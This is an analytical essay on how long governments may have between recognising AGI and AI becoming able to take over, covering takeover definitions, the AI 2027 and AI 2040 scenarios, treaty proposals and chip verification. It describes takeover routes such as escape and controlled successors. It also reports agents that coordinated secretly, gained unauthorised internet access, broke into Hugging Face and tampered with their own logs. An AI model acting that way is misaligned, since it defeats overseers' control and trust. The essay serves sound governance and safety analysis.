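# The time between governments recognising advanced AI and AI becoming able to take over

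## What the interval is and how its two ends are defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Some forecasters expect two turning points as it approaches. The first is recognition, sometimes called "wakeup", when senior government officials come to believe that AGI is near and treat it as needing exceptional action. The second is when AI systems become able to seize control of the world from humans. Between the two, governments would have both a reason to take unprecedented steps on AI and some chance that those steps would work. The window is the length of that interval, assuming governments do nothing to delay its end.

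The second turning point comes during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years. Takeoff leads to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for the case where this loop compresses years of advances into months or less.

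AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humans. The worry mostly concerns misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader concept, loss of control, in which one or more systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system could meet that definition and still be far from controlling the world. According to the report, loss of control requires both the capability to undermine human control and the propensity to do so. The end of the interval depends only on capability. It comes when AI is takeover-capable, meaning that it could plausibly take over if it tried, whether or not it ever would.

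An AI's capability to take over can affect its propensity to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan leads towards takeover, and only if the choice is rational from its own perspective. The AI must therefore see some realistic chance of success. If so, an attempt starts to make sense for a misaligned system at roughly the date when AI becomes takeover-capable.

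Nobody seems to have published a definition of the interval that fixes both ends. Writers have discussed the ends separately or used a related interval. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, warned that the United States might have only three years to act, counted from the time of the talk and not from when officials become convinced. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that a three-year gap between near-human AGI and obvious superintelligence would make takeover about a third as likely. That gap begins with a technical event, not with government recognition.

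### When recognition begins

The date on which a government recognises advanced AI depends on whose recognition counts, which depends on what the government is meant to do next. A president and a few advisers can issue an emergency order, but a law needs majorities in both houses of Congress. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Marsh estimated that a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood the situation in 2025. They could be enough if they included the president, but could do very little if they were all junior staff.

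Recognition can also lapse, which puts a country back before the first turning point. Marsh notes that a new administration can replace the old one's priorities and competences every four years, and gives this as a reason to build up knowledge in Congress, where membership turns over more slowly. A participant in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, made the same point about a report that officials knew AGI was coming. The participant said that the report described the previous administration, and that the change of government had broken the usual continuity of institutional knowledge.

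The start date also depends on which governments need to recognise advanced AI. If the United States means to act alone, only its own recognition matters. An agreement with China cannot start until both governments are convinced, so the interval for an agreement begins at the later of the two dates. If American officials reach that point in January 2028 and Chinese officials in October, nine months of the American window will have passed before serious talks begin. Other governments matter less for the start date, though some of them would have to join any lasting arrangement. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes awareness of frontier AI as still uneven across European governments.

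The content of the belief matters as much as who holds it. CFG defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". An official could accept that such systems are coming and see them as the source of an economic boom, or as a weapon to acquire before a rival does. Marsh's much more demanding standard requires policymakers to understand how developers train AI systems, where the chips come from, why the automation of AI research is the core problem, that alignment may be hard, that much development already happens in secret, and that some useful measures need a long lead time. Very few heads of government will ever understand all of this, so a definition that required it would put recognition off indefinitely. A more workable standard is that leaders believe AGI is close and dangerous enough to justify exceptional measures, and have advisers who understand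 the rest.

Even leaders who meet that standard could choose opposite policies. Marsh describes one plan in which the United States and China agree to slow takeoff and check each other's compliance. In another, an equally convinced US government builds a lead of at least a year over China, sabotages projects that will not cooperate, and uses the lead to work on making AI safe. The interval begins with recognition in both cases.

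The hardest choice in defining recognition is whether officials must be ready to act or need only believe. In the LessWrong thread, one participant argued that officials who believed AGI was imminent and took no decisive action had not grasped the situation, and concluded that the government "hasn't a clue". This participant doubted the AI companies' timelines, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would warrant drastic steps. The argument has some force against officials who merely repeat a forecast. But people often believe in a danger and fail to act because they disagree about the remedy or fear its consequences. A definition that required readiness to act would count such people as not having recognised the danger, which would hide one of the main things that could go wrong.

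Public statements are an even weaker test. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says a growing number already have, and supports this with quotations, including one that describes AI as the biggest technological threat since the atomic bomb. Committing money, staff or political capital would be better evidence, because a politician can say such a thing at a hearing and do nothing about it afterwards.

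Whether recognition is dated by belief or by action also affects how to calculate the time left to carry out a plan. Suppose leaders become convinced in January and approve a plan in April. An interval that starts in January includes the three months spent deciding, which have to be subtracted, while one that starts in April already excludes them. Both methods leave the same amount of time, unless someone starts in April and mistakenly subtracts the three months anyway. The definition used at the outset puts recognition close to January, when officials have accepted that something exceptional is needed but have not yet chosen what.

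### When AI becomes able to take over

In 2025, AI safety researchers trying to define "takeover-capable" started with this definition: an AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it were motivated to try and no other actor had powerful AI. The definition included indirect routes, such as escaping, building a stronger successor that the AI controlled and taking over through it, or helping the AI's developers or a foreign adversary grab power.

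The problem is the assumption that nobody else has powerful AI. With that advantage, a leading AI company or a rival state could keep developing better systems without competition. Even starting from today's models, its chance of ending up in control might well exceed 25%. Current AI would then count as takeover-capable, mostly because of the assumption and very little because of its own abilities, and the window would already be over, which is plainly not what anyone meant.

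One fix keeps the 25% but requires the AI itself to end up holding the power, even if it gets there by helping or deceiving people. That excludes present systems. Another fix drops the ability threshold and compares two imagined futures. In one, developers immediately acquire good judgement about which power-seeking models are too dangerous to deploy; in the other, they acquire it six months later. If the delay at least doubles the risk of an AI-assisted takeover, AI has reached the dangerous level. This is a sensible way to define what people care about, but it requires estimating the probability of takeover in both futures, and nobody can estimate even one of these well.

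The interval ends when AI becomes takeover-capable, meaning that plausible interventions on known human institutions, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. The AI could be able to take over by itself, in a way that outside pressure can no longer stop. Copies running unmonitored inside a single company would not qualify if the government could defeat them by forcing the company to improve its security. Alternatively, a group of people could be able to use the AI to seize power so quickly that they could resist any intervention.

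This test suits the window better because it marks the point after which telling the world about the danger stops helping much. Its weakness is the word "plausible". If only China could build powerful AI, hardly any intervention would stop it for good, because it could develop its own supply chains and move its data centres underground. The answer in the exchange was that delay counts as success. Under this test, the end date also depends partly on the government. A state that can shut down a data centre within a week has more plausible interventions than one that would need a year to find it, so the same AI may be past the threshold for one country but not for another.

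Counting human power grabs as takeovers probably makes the interval end earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the risk of people seizing power with AI comes earlier than the risk of AI takeover, because a takeover is easier when the AIs are assisting humans who already have power. A coup that leaves people in charge is not strictly an AI takeover, but the difference may not matter much to a government that wants to know how long it can still act. An estimate of the interval should state which of the two events it ends with.

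Present AI systems do not seem able to escape human control on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found weak plausibility for most components of such a scenario. It also warned policymakers to treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk, since the relevant dynamics may appear only at capability levels that nobody has tested yet.

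The end of the interval can also be defined by governments' powers rather than the AI's. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks when governments would become unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. That could happen well before any system can take over. Chips may spread to too many places to track, or better algorithms may let a small hidden cluster train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. An official might therefore recognise the danger a year before AI could take over and find that the most effective measures are no longer possible.

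Barnett adds that these pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how far hardware can spread before it has spread too far, or can tell before a system is trained what abilities it will have. The same must hold for takeover-capable AI. The formulas below need an end date, but officials will not know that date in advance, and people may learn that it has passed only afterwards.

### Why the threshold may belong to many systems at once

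AI capable of takeover could be many copies of one model rather than a single system. Developers run the same model in many copies, and Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads copies of a frontier model across many chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, a single leading developer's compute could run a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. None of these systems would need to be superintelligent. A million competent hackers, engineers and negotiators who work without rest and share a goal could attempt things that none of them could alone.

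Whether they would share a goal is a separate question, but there is some evidence that AI agents can coordinate. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on tests of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. This was nowhere near a takeover, but it was a joint effort that testing a single agent could not have revealed.

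The threshold therefore depends on how capable each copy is, how many copies run, and how well they work together. A developer could cross it by buying more chips or connecting separate systems, without releasing a new model. Systems from different companies could also cross it jointly, though no single company would detect the change in its own tests.

### The arithmetic

With both ends defined, the calculation is simple:

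Window = date of takeover-capable AI − date of recognition

Usable time = window − time to decide − time to execute

A measure such as a system for monitoring data centres might take 3 months to decide on and 18 months to carry out. With a window of 24 months, that leaves 3 months of usable time. With a window of 12 months, the government would finish the work 9 months after AI became able to take over.

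The shortfall is specific to this measure. An order that takes one month to decide and four to carry out would fit into the same 12 months with seven to spare. Work done before recognition also reduces the time needed. If a government had already completed 12 of the 18 months of execution, the short window would again leave 3 months. And if the end date is set by whether a few months of intervention would still suffice, it already allows for some execution time. If "a few months" means three, one should subtract only 15 of the 18.

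Nobody knows either date, so the window has a range of possible lengths, which depends on how the dates are related. Suppose recognition comes in 2027 or 2029 and takeover-capable AI arrives in 2028 or 2030, with even odds in each case.

| Recognition | Takeover-capable AI | Window | Chance if the dates are independent | Chance if early goes with early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 1 year | 25% | 50% |
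| 2027 | 2030 | 3 years | 25% | 0% |
| 2029 | 2028 | None | 25% | 0% |
| 2029 | 2030 | 1 year | 25% | 50% |

If the date governments recognise advanced AI and the date AI becomes able to take over are independent, there is a 25% chance that the AI arrives a year before officials notice, leaving no window. If early recognition always goes with early AI, and late recognition with late AI, the window is always one year. The average gap is one year in both cases (counting the missing window as minus one), so the average hides what matters most here, the chance of having no window.

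Linking the dates removes both the worst outcome and the only one in which a slow measure could succeed. The measure that takes 21 months to decide and execute never fits into the one-year window that linked dates give. With independent dates, there is a 25% chance of a three-year window, in which the measure would fit with 15 months left over.

There is a good reason to expect some link. Officials may respond to what AI can do, so that a certain level of capability triggers recognition whenever it arrives. Suppose that level is fixed. The window is then the time that AI takes to get from the alarming level to the takeover-capable level:

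Window = progress needed between the two levels ÷ speed of progress

In this formula, the length of the window does not depend on the date of AGI. If AI reaches every level three years later than expected, recognition moves from 2027 to 2030 and takeover-capable AI from 2028 to 2031, so the window is still one year. A slower takeoff lengthens the window. If going from the first level to the second would take two years at today's pace, it would take six months at four times that pace and about ten weeks at ten times, a speed that Chan and colleagues think possible after full automation of AI research.

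Later AGI lengthens the window between recognition and takeover-capable AI only if something other than capability triggers recognition. For example, if recognition comes in 2029 because a new president takes office already convinced, then moving takeover-capable AI from 2030 to 2033 lengthens the window from one year to four. If capability triggers recognition, later AGI instead gives governments more time before recognition, which they could use to prepare if someone persuaded them to.

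The end date also has to be an estimate of when AI would become able to take over if governments did nothing. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader remarked that the scenario seems to assume that political leaders are convinced by 2028. If superintelligence is used as a stand-in for takeover-capable AI, which might well come sooner, the interval is two years. Measuring to 2040 would give twelve years, but the extra ten depend on governments acting in the first two, which an official who planned around twelve years would see no hurry to do.

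Ordinary forecasts can introduce the same error unnoticed, because a forecaster's date for superintelligence may already account for possible government intervention. If a forecaster expects superintelligence in 2030 without intervention and in 2040 with it, and thinks the two are equally likely, the average is 2035. Subtracting a recognition date of 2028 gives seven years, but governments would have only two years to decide whether to intervene.

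## The view that the window will be too short to use

Some of the people most worried about AI takeover expect governments to grasp the danger only when they can no longer do much about it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies automate their own research, and progress speeds up inside the companies first.
2. Outsiders see the results late, because the companies keep their best systems to themselves.
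3. Senior officials therefore become convinced only once takeoff is under way.
4. What remains of the window is shorter than any serious state action takes.

The best-known version of this view is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. OpenBrain wants its best model, Agent-2, mainly for that research and has little reason to sell it. Its safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company cites this danger as a reason for keeping it in-house. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what the model can do, while the public has what *AI 2027* calls an "increasingly delayed understanding of the frontier". OpenBrain had agreed to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but the agreement covered only external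 deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models that the company uses internally.

The delay matters more as research accelerates. In the AI 2027 scenario, rival companies release models in July 2027 that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. A six-month delay matters little at an ordinary pace of research, but by September OpenBrain's algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. At that rate, the same delay would hide 25 years of ordinary progress.

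### The window in *AI 2027*

The story gives enough dates to calculate a window. All of these events take place in 2027.

| Month | AI | US government |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | About 50 officials know its full abilities |
| February | China steals Agent-2 | After a briefing, AI rises from fifth to second on the list of priorities; the President puts off major action |
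| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder, raises the pace to 4 times normal | No new step |
| May | Agent-3 remains in-house | The President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent, and tighten security |
| August | Research runs at about 25 times normal speed | The White House accepts that an intelligence explosion is under way and draws up emergency plans |
| September | Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research; the safety team finds signs that it is misaligned | No new step |
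| October | OpenBrain is still using Agent-4 | After a leak to the press, officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November | Agent-4 produces Agent-5 | The President turns down a Chinese offer to pause |
| December | Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup | Senior officials come to rely on its advice |

The window most naturally ends in December 2027. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, though people could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried. The AIs don't kill nearly everyone until mid-2030, so counting to then would overstate the window by two and a half years.

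The start date is more debatable. The window is seven months long if it starts in May, when the President's circle comes to believe in AGI. But in May the advisers disagree about what AGI would mean, and they do little except improve security. August fits the definition of recognition better, because defence officials are by then seriously considering things that had been hypothetical a year earlier. Starting in August makes the window four months long, with two months left when the committee votes in October.

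An order that takes five months in all would fit into the seven months but not into the four-month window. A monitoring system that takes 21 months would be too slow for either.

But AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which the window is long enough to use. The committee votes 6–4 the other way, with only two of its ten members changing their minds. OpenBrain cuts the link between the copies of Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. AI 2027 stresses that this ending is not a recommendation, but it shows that a few months can be enough for actions that a president or a committee already inside the company can simply order. They are not enough for a treaty with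 China, at least if work on it starts from nothing in August.

According to a note to *AI 2027*, the story was closer to the authors' mode, the single most likely course of events, than to their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which ranged from 2028 to 2035. Several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed their forecasts back. In January 2026 the authors replied, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that some of these reports had compared the old mode with new medians, though they acknowledged that they had not reported the old medians very prominently.

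Since then, the dates they forecast have moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A later AI Futures Project update shortened the timelines slightly more. In July, Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that the world was still on track for a "really scary status quo", in which superintelligence develops over about a year. Larsen and Kokotajlo want that development to take many years, perhaps a decade, and helped write *AI 2040* as a plan for achieving this.

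Later dates do not by themselves give governments more time to act if officials respond to what AI can do. In the story, the last month of human control comes nine months after the superhuman coder. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2028 and events then move at the same pace, that month falls in the spring of 2029, and officials who recognise advanced AI at the same stage still have only four months. If events instead moved at a quarter of the pace they do after August in the story, officials would have sixteen months.

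### The case for acting before governments are convinced

If officials are going to be convinced too late, the measures have to come first. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its main terms are:

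- **Training.** The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.
- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of recent years, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments also have to find the chips that already exist.
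- **Research.** Members prohibit work that would advance frontier AI or make the treaty harder to verify. Existing models and specialised uses such as self-driving cars can continue.
- **Enforcement.** Members start with diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who builds towards superintelligence, and can escalate to disrupting the project.

The research ban is the most unusual term, and it is there because better algorithms would weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the limit equally strict would mean lowering it to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years, so inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers.

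The draft is based on the belief that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies stopping. The argument against waiting is more practical. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop at the last moment may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, states must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. While governments wait, chips will spread and states may build secret facilities. One country also cannot stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

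They admit that the halt would have serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the surrender of the American lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Ending the halt poses another problem. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, responding to an earlier call for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, asked how anyone could prove that without building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he worried that governments would have to set up an official body to build it and would then control it alone. The MIRI draft does not dispel this worry, since it lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions.

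Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reaches a similar conclusion from a different deadline. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) had made the fuller argument, calling on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. Miotti argues that such a treaty is enforceable today because almost all the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and because satellites can see the data centres. Like Barnett, Miotti warns that monitoring could become impossible, perhaps within a few years.

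This deadline does not depend on a fast takeoff or on secrecy inside companies, so someone who found *AI 2027* far-fetched could still accept it. It also allows years, compared with months in *AI 2027*. That makes a treaty look less hopeless, but it weakens the case for signing one before governments are persuaded, because a few years might be enough to persuade them.

### Where the argument is weakest

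In *AI 2027*, secrecy delays governments less than the argument requires. Congress, the public and foreign allies are not told, but OpenBrain briefs the White House in February because the executive is the one body that could stop the company and would be displeased to find out later. The President then has ten months before the end, but disbelief and fear of losing to China use up most of them. Late information is therefore a good reason to doubt that legislatures or allied governments will act in time, but a weaker reason to doubt that a president could.

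The claim that officials become convinced only during takeoff is the weakest of the four. It assumes that nothing short of automated research will alarm them. In reality, the American government had already responded to AI's hacking abilities by June 2026, when Miotti described new voluntary pre-release reviews of models, and export controls that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. But Miotti complained that the government had seen a dangerous cyberweapon and missed the larger threat. The fictional officials do the same in February 2027, when they are most interested in what Agent-2 could do in cyberwarfare. A lesser shock starts the window early only if it leads officials to recognise the larger threat.

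If a shock had convinced the White House in the story's January 2027 instead of its August, the window would have been eleven months. The five-month order would have fitted with six months to spare, but the 21-month monitoring system would still have been ten months late. Early shocks can therefore give governments time for some measures, but the claim that they will have no time still holds for the slow measures on which a verified treaty depends. Those need either a much earlier start or a slower takeoff than the story's.

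### Would an unconvinced government agree to a halt?

Asking a government to halt AI before it recognises the danger is close to a contradiction. A halt is an exceptional measure, and a government that accepted the risk as a reason for one would have met the definition of recognition. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders need not be certain, since a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. But they also expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the risk, and write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in mid-2025. Their treaty therefore depends on the same change of mind that, according to the pessimistic argument, will come too late.

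In September 2026, more than 70 members of both houses of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, which the government called the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). These efforts show that some legislators are convinced well before takeoff, but not that an unconvinced executive will go along with them.

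Miotti's historical comparisons support the same conclusion. The one in the June essay is nuclear non-proliferation, which governments negotiated after two cities had been destroyed and nobody doubted that the weapons worked. The ozone layer, which Miotti (2025) used in *The AI Ban We Need*, is a better precedent for acting early. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still working out what caused the Antarctic hole. But the treaty at first required only a cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and the full phase-out came later, as the evidence grew.

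A more realistic request is that governments build the ability to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments decide to. Governments can build it without committing to use it. A government that thought takeover far-fetched might still want to know where the chips are, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Barnett and Scher expect the work to take "months or more", and a government that began only after being convinced would not have that time.

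A state might also agree to a halt because it is losing, even if it does not fear an AI takeover. In *AI 2027*, China seeks an arms control treaty in August because it has fallen behind, but American diplomats show no interest. The leading country has the most to give up, and no halt can work without its agreement.

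## The view that governments can use the window if they prepare

Other planners look beyond an off switch and try to work out in advance what governments and companies should do with whatever time they have. Several of them wrote *AI 2027* and fear the kind of fast takeoff it describes, but they think a window of a year or two could be enough for a government with a plan ready.

People who hold this view sort their plans by political will, meaning how much those in charge would give up to reduce the risk. They do this because political will largely determines how much time anyone can gain. A company acting alone can slow down only until a competitor overtakes it. A government can slow down every company on its territory, but not those abroad. Two governments that together control almost all advanced chips can slow down everyone.

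### Plans for different amounts of will and time

Greenblatt (2025) described four such plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Plan A requires a strong international agreement and gains about ten years, which leaves room for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work. In Plan C, which needs no government, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to make its AIs trustworthy enough to take over the safety research, though the handoff may be rough. Plan D is for a company whose leaders are mostly unconvinced of the risk. A small team, perhaps ten people, gets a limited share of the compute, tries to get useful research from the AIs, and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe.

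Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying and the most useful work is to build political will.

Ten years would help much more than nine months because the safety work comes in stages. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described the stages in a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers first build systems to contain AIs that may be misaligned, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another and teams of attackers testing the defences. Then they redesign training until they have AIs that are honest, cooperative and as capable as top human experts. Finally, vast numbers of those AIs work out how to make superintelligence safe. Nine months might be enough for the first stage. One to three years might allow a serious attempt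 at the second, including restarting some training runs with a different design. The third probably requires Plan A. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research, but thinks a few years could be enough with trustworthy AIs doing research.

The length of the window limits which plans governments can use, because the plans that gain the most time also tend to take the longest to start. Plan C requires only one company to decide, but even that is a lot to ask. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explicitly assumes that the leading company is responsible and willing to slow down for several months. Plan B needs a convinced government and some way of staying ahead of foreign rivals. Plan A needs two convinced governments and a way for each to check on the other. With only the four months in *AI 2027*, officials could probably start Plan B or C but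 not negotiate Plan A from scratch.

But within the window, a government only has to complete the first step of Plan A that stops dangerous training. That step postpones the end of the window, which leaves time for the rest of the plan. The most detailed plan of this kind depends on stopping dangerous training before completing the rest.

### How *AI 2040* gets the two governments to a deal

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Thomas Larsen was the lead author, and Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were among the other five. Hamamoto (2026) goes through its 90 pages and supplements in detail in *What Is AI 2040?*. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how Plan A could succeed. In its scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the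 US military budget. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a deal to China.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains what changes the government's mind in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Officials go through several "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in 2026. They conclude that AI is getting out of hand, but also that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it.

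Alexander says openly that the story assumes the American government is wise. America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves realistically. *AI 2040* assumes that officials are convinced before takeoff is under way and works out what they could do, so it does not rebut the claim that they will be convinced only later. If they did nothing, AI could replace human programmers by early 2030, and superintelligence would arrive about a year after that. A president who acts during 2029 therefore has one to two years before superintelligence.

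China's agreement required more argument. In the story, Beijing already worries about job losses, social instability, rogue AI and what the United States might do to it with superintelligence. It is also losing the AI race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the real Chinese leadership probably does not yet think this way, because it gives little weight to loss of control and believes that waiting works in its favour. As long as it believes both, it has no reason to sign. That would change when it realised that the American advantage in chips was going to last and that superintelligence was only a few years away.

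The terms are meant to give both sides something. The United States keeps its lead in compute but gives up its lead in algorithms, because all companies have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States would be the harder side to persuade, since the country in the lead tends to think the situation is fine.

### Counting the chips

A deal between governments that do not trust each other has to be based on something they can count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things that states can verify now or in the near future, including the amount of compute, roughly where it is and what its owners use it for. Algorithms are much harder to check, because anyone can copy them in seconds.

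In *AI 2040*, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and their suppliers make the first declarations of chips, and analysts in many countries compare the purchases with the sales. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, by then about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts still cannot trace about 1% of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. They find half of these chips in data centres that they spot on satellite images. For the other half, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

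Alexander says the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centres the size of small towns that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and governments could trace most of the others through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. Hamamoto points out that the scenario itself uses a different measure, in which each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Kokotajlo's figure of 99% is the share of useful compute that is in large data centres. The three figures are roughly consistent, but only the scenario's figure is about deliberate cheating by a state.

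One per cent of the world's AI chips is also a large number. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the world has about 280 million, and 1% is 2.8 million. A frontier training run today takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a state that gathered all the missing chips in one place could train models far larger than today's. The authors reply that it would still be slow compared with everyone else. They modelled a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station and, by Alexander's account, found that with the hidden 1.5% it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

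Chip smuggling could spoil a deal even if nobody meant to cheat. Kokotajlo worries that China may not know where its smuggled chips are, and so could not prove that it was complying. He therefore wants the United States to either enforce its chip export controls properly or repeal them.

### Inspecting the data centres

Once the two governments have found the chips, they move them into licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can visit, and inspectors at the chip factories make sure new chips go there too. The hard part is checking what the chips are doing without learning all the owner's secrets. In the first year, existing models may keep answering users, but nobody may train new ones.

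*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to enforce such a rule. Taps on the network cables record the data passing between machines. The owner commits in advance to a record of what the machines computed, so it cannot change its account later. Inspectors then pick random samples and rerun them on computers with no outside connection to check whether the results match.

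Inspectors need to rerun only a small random sample of the work, because large-scale cheating gives them many chances to catch it. If they rerun one batch in every thousand, they will catch an owner who slips in 100 forbidden batches only about 10% of the time, but one who slips in 5,000 more than 99% of the time. Random checks therefore work best against long training runs, which are the most important for the deal to prevent.

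Nobody has yet built all this at the necessary scale. Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that checking data centres appears possible "within a few years", but only with serious effort. Checking would require special-purpose hardware in each data centre, and another data centre that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets.

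Kokotajlo disputes that Plan A has to wait out those lead times, which look too long if the window is only a year. He argues that the United States and China could send people into the data centres tomorrow to touch the chips and confirm that they are cold and switched off. The two countries could then build the monitored data centres in a crash programme of 6 to 18 months while everything else stayed off.

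Switching off chips is expensive because they can't serve customers while they are off. If the monitoring devices already existed, engineers could fit them to working data centres with little effect on the economy. Kokotajlo estimates that the first batch of hardware would cost under $10 billion, and that later costs would be 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The main reason to prepare is therefore to make a halt cheap enough for a president to choose, rather than to make it possible. This may be the best argument for starting before anyone in power is convinced.

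### From 2030 to 2040

The first halt in *AI 2040* lasts about six months. By 2030 most of the world has joined the deal, and research starts again under four principles:

- Countries slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- Companies publish almost all their research, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, so that nobody has a monopoly.
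- Progress comes from more chips instead of better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot make the world forget an algorithm.

AI then improves within a capability limit that the United States and China raise together. In 2035 it matches the best human experts in every field, and the two countries stop there to let those AIs work on alignment. Regulators don't begin to allow a careful advance to superintelligence until 2040.

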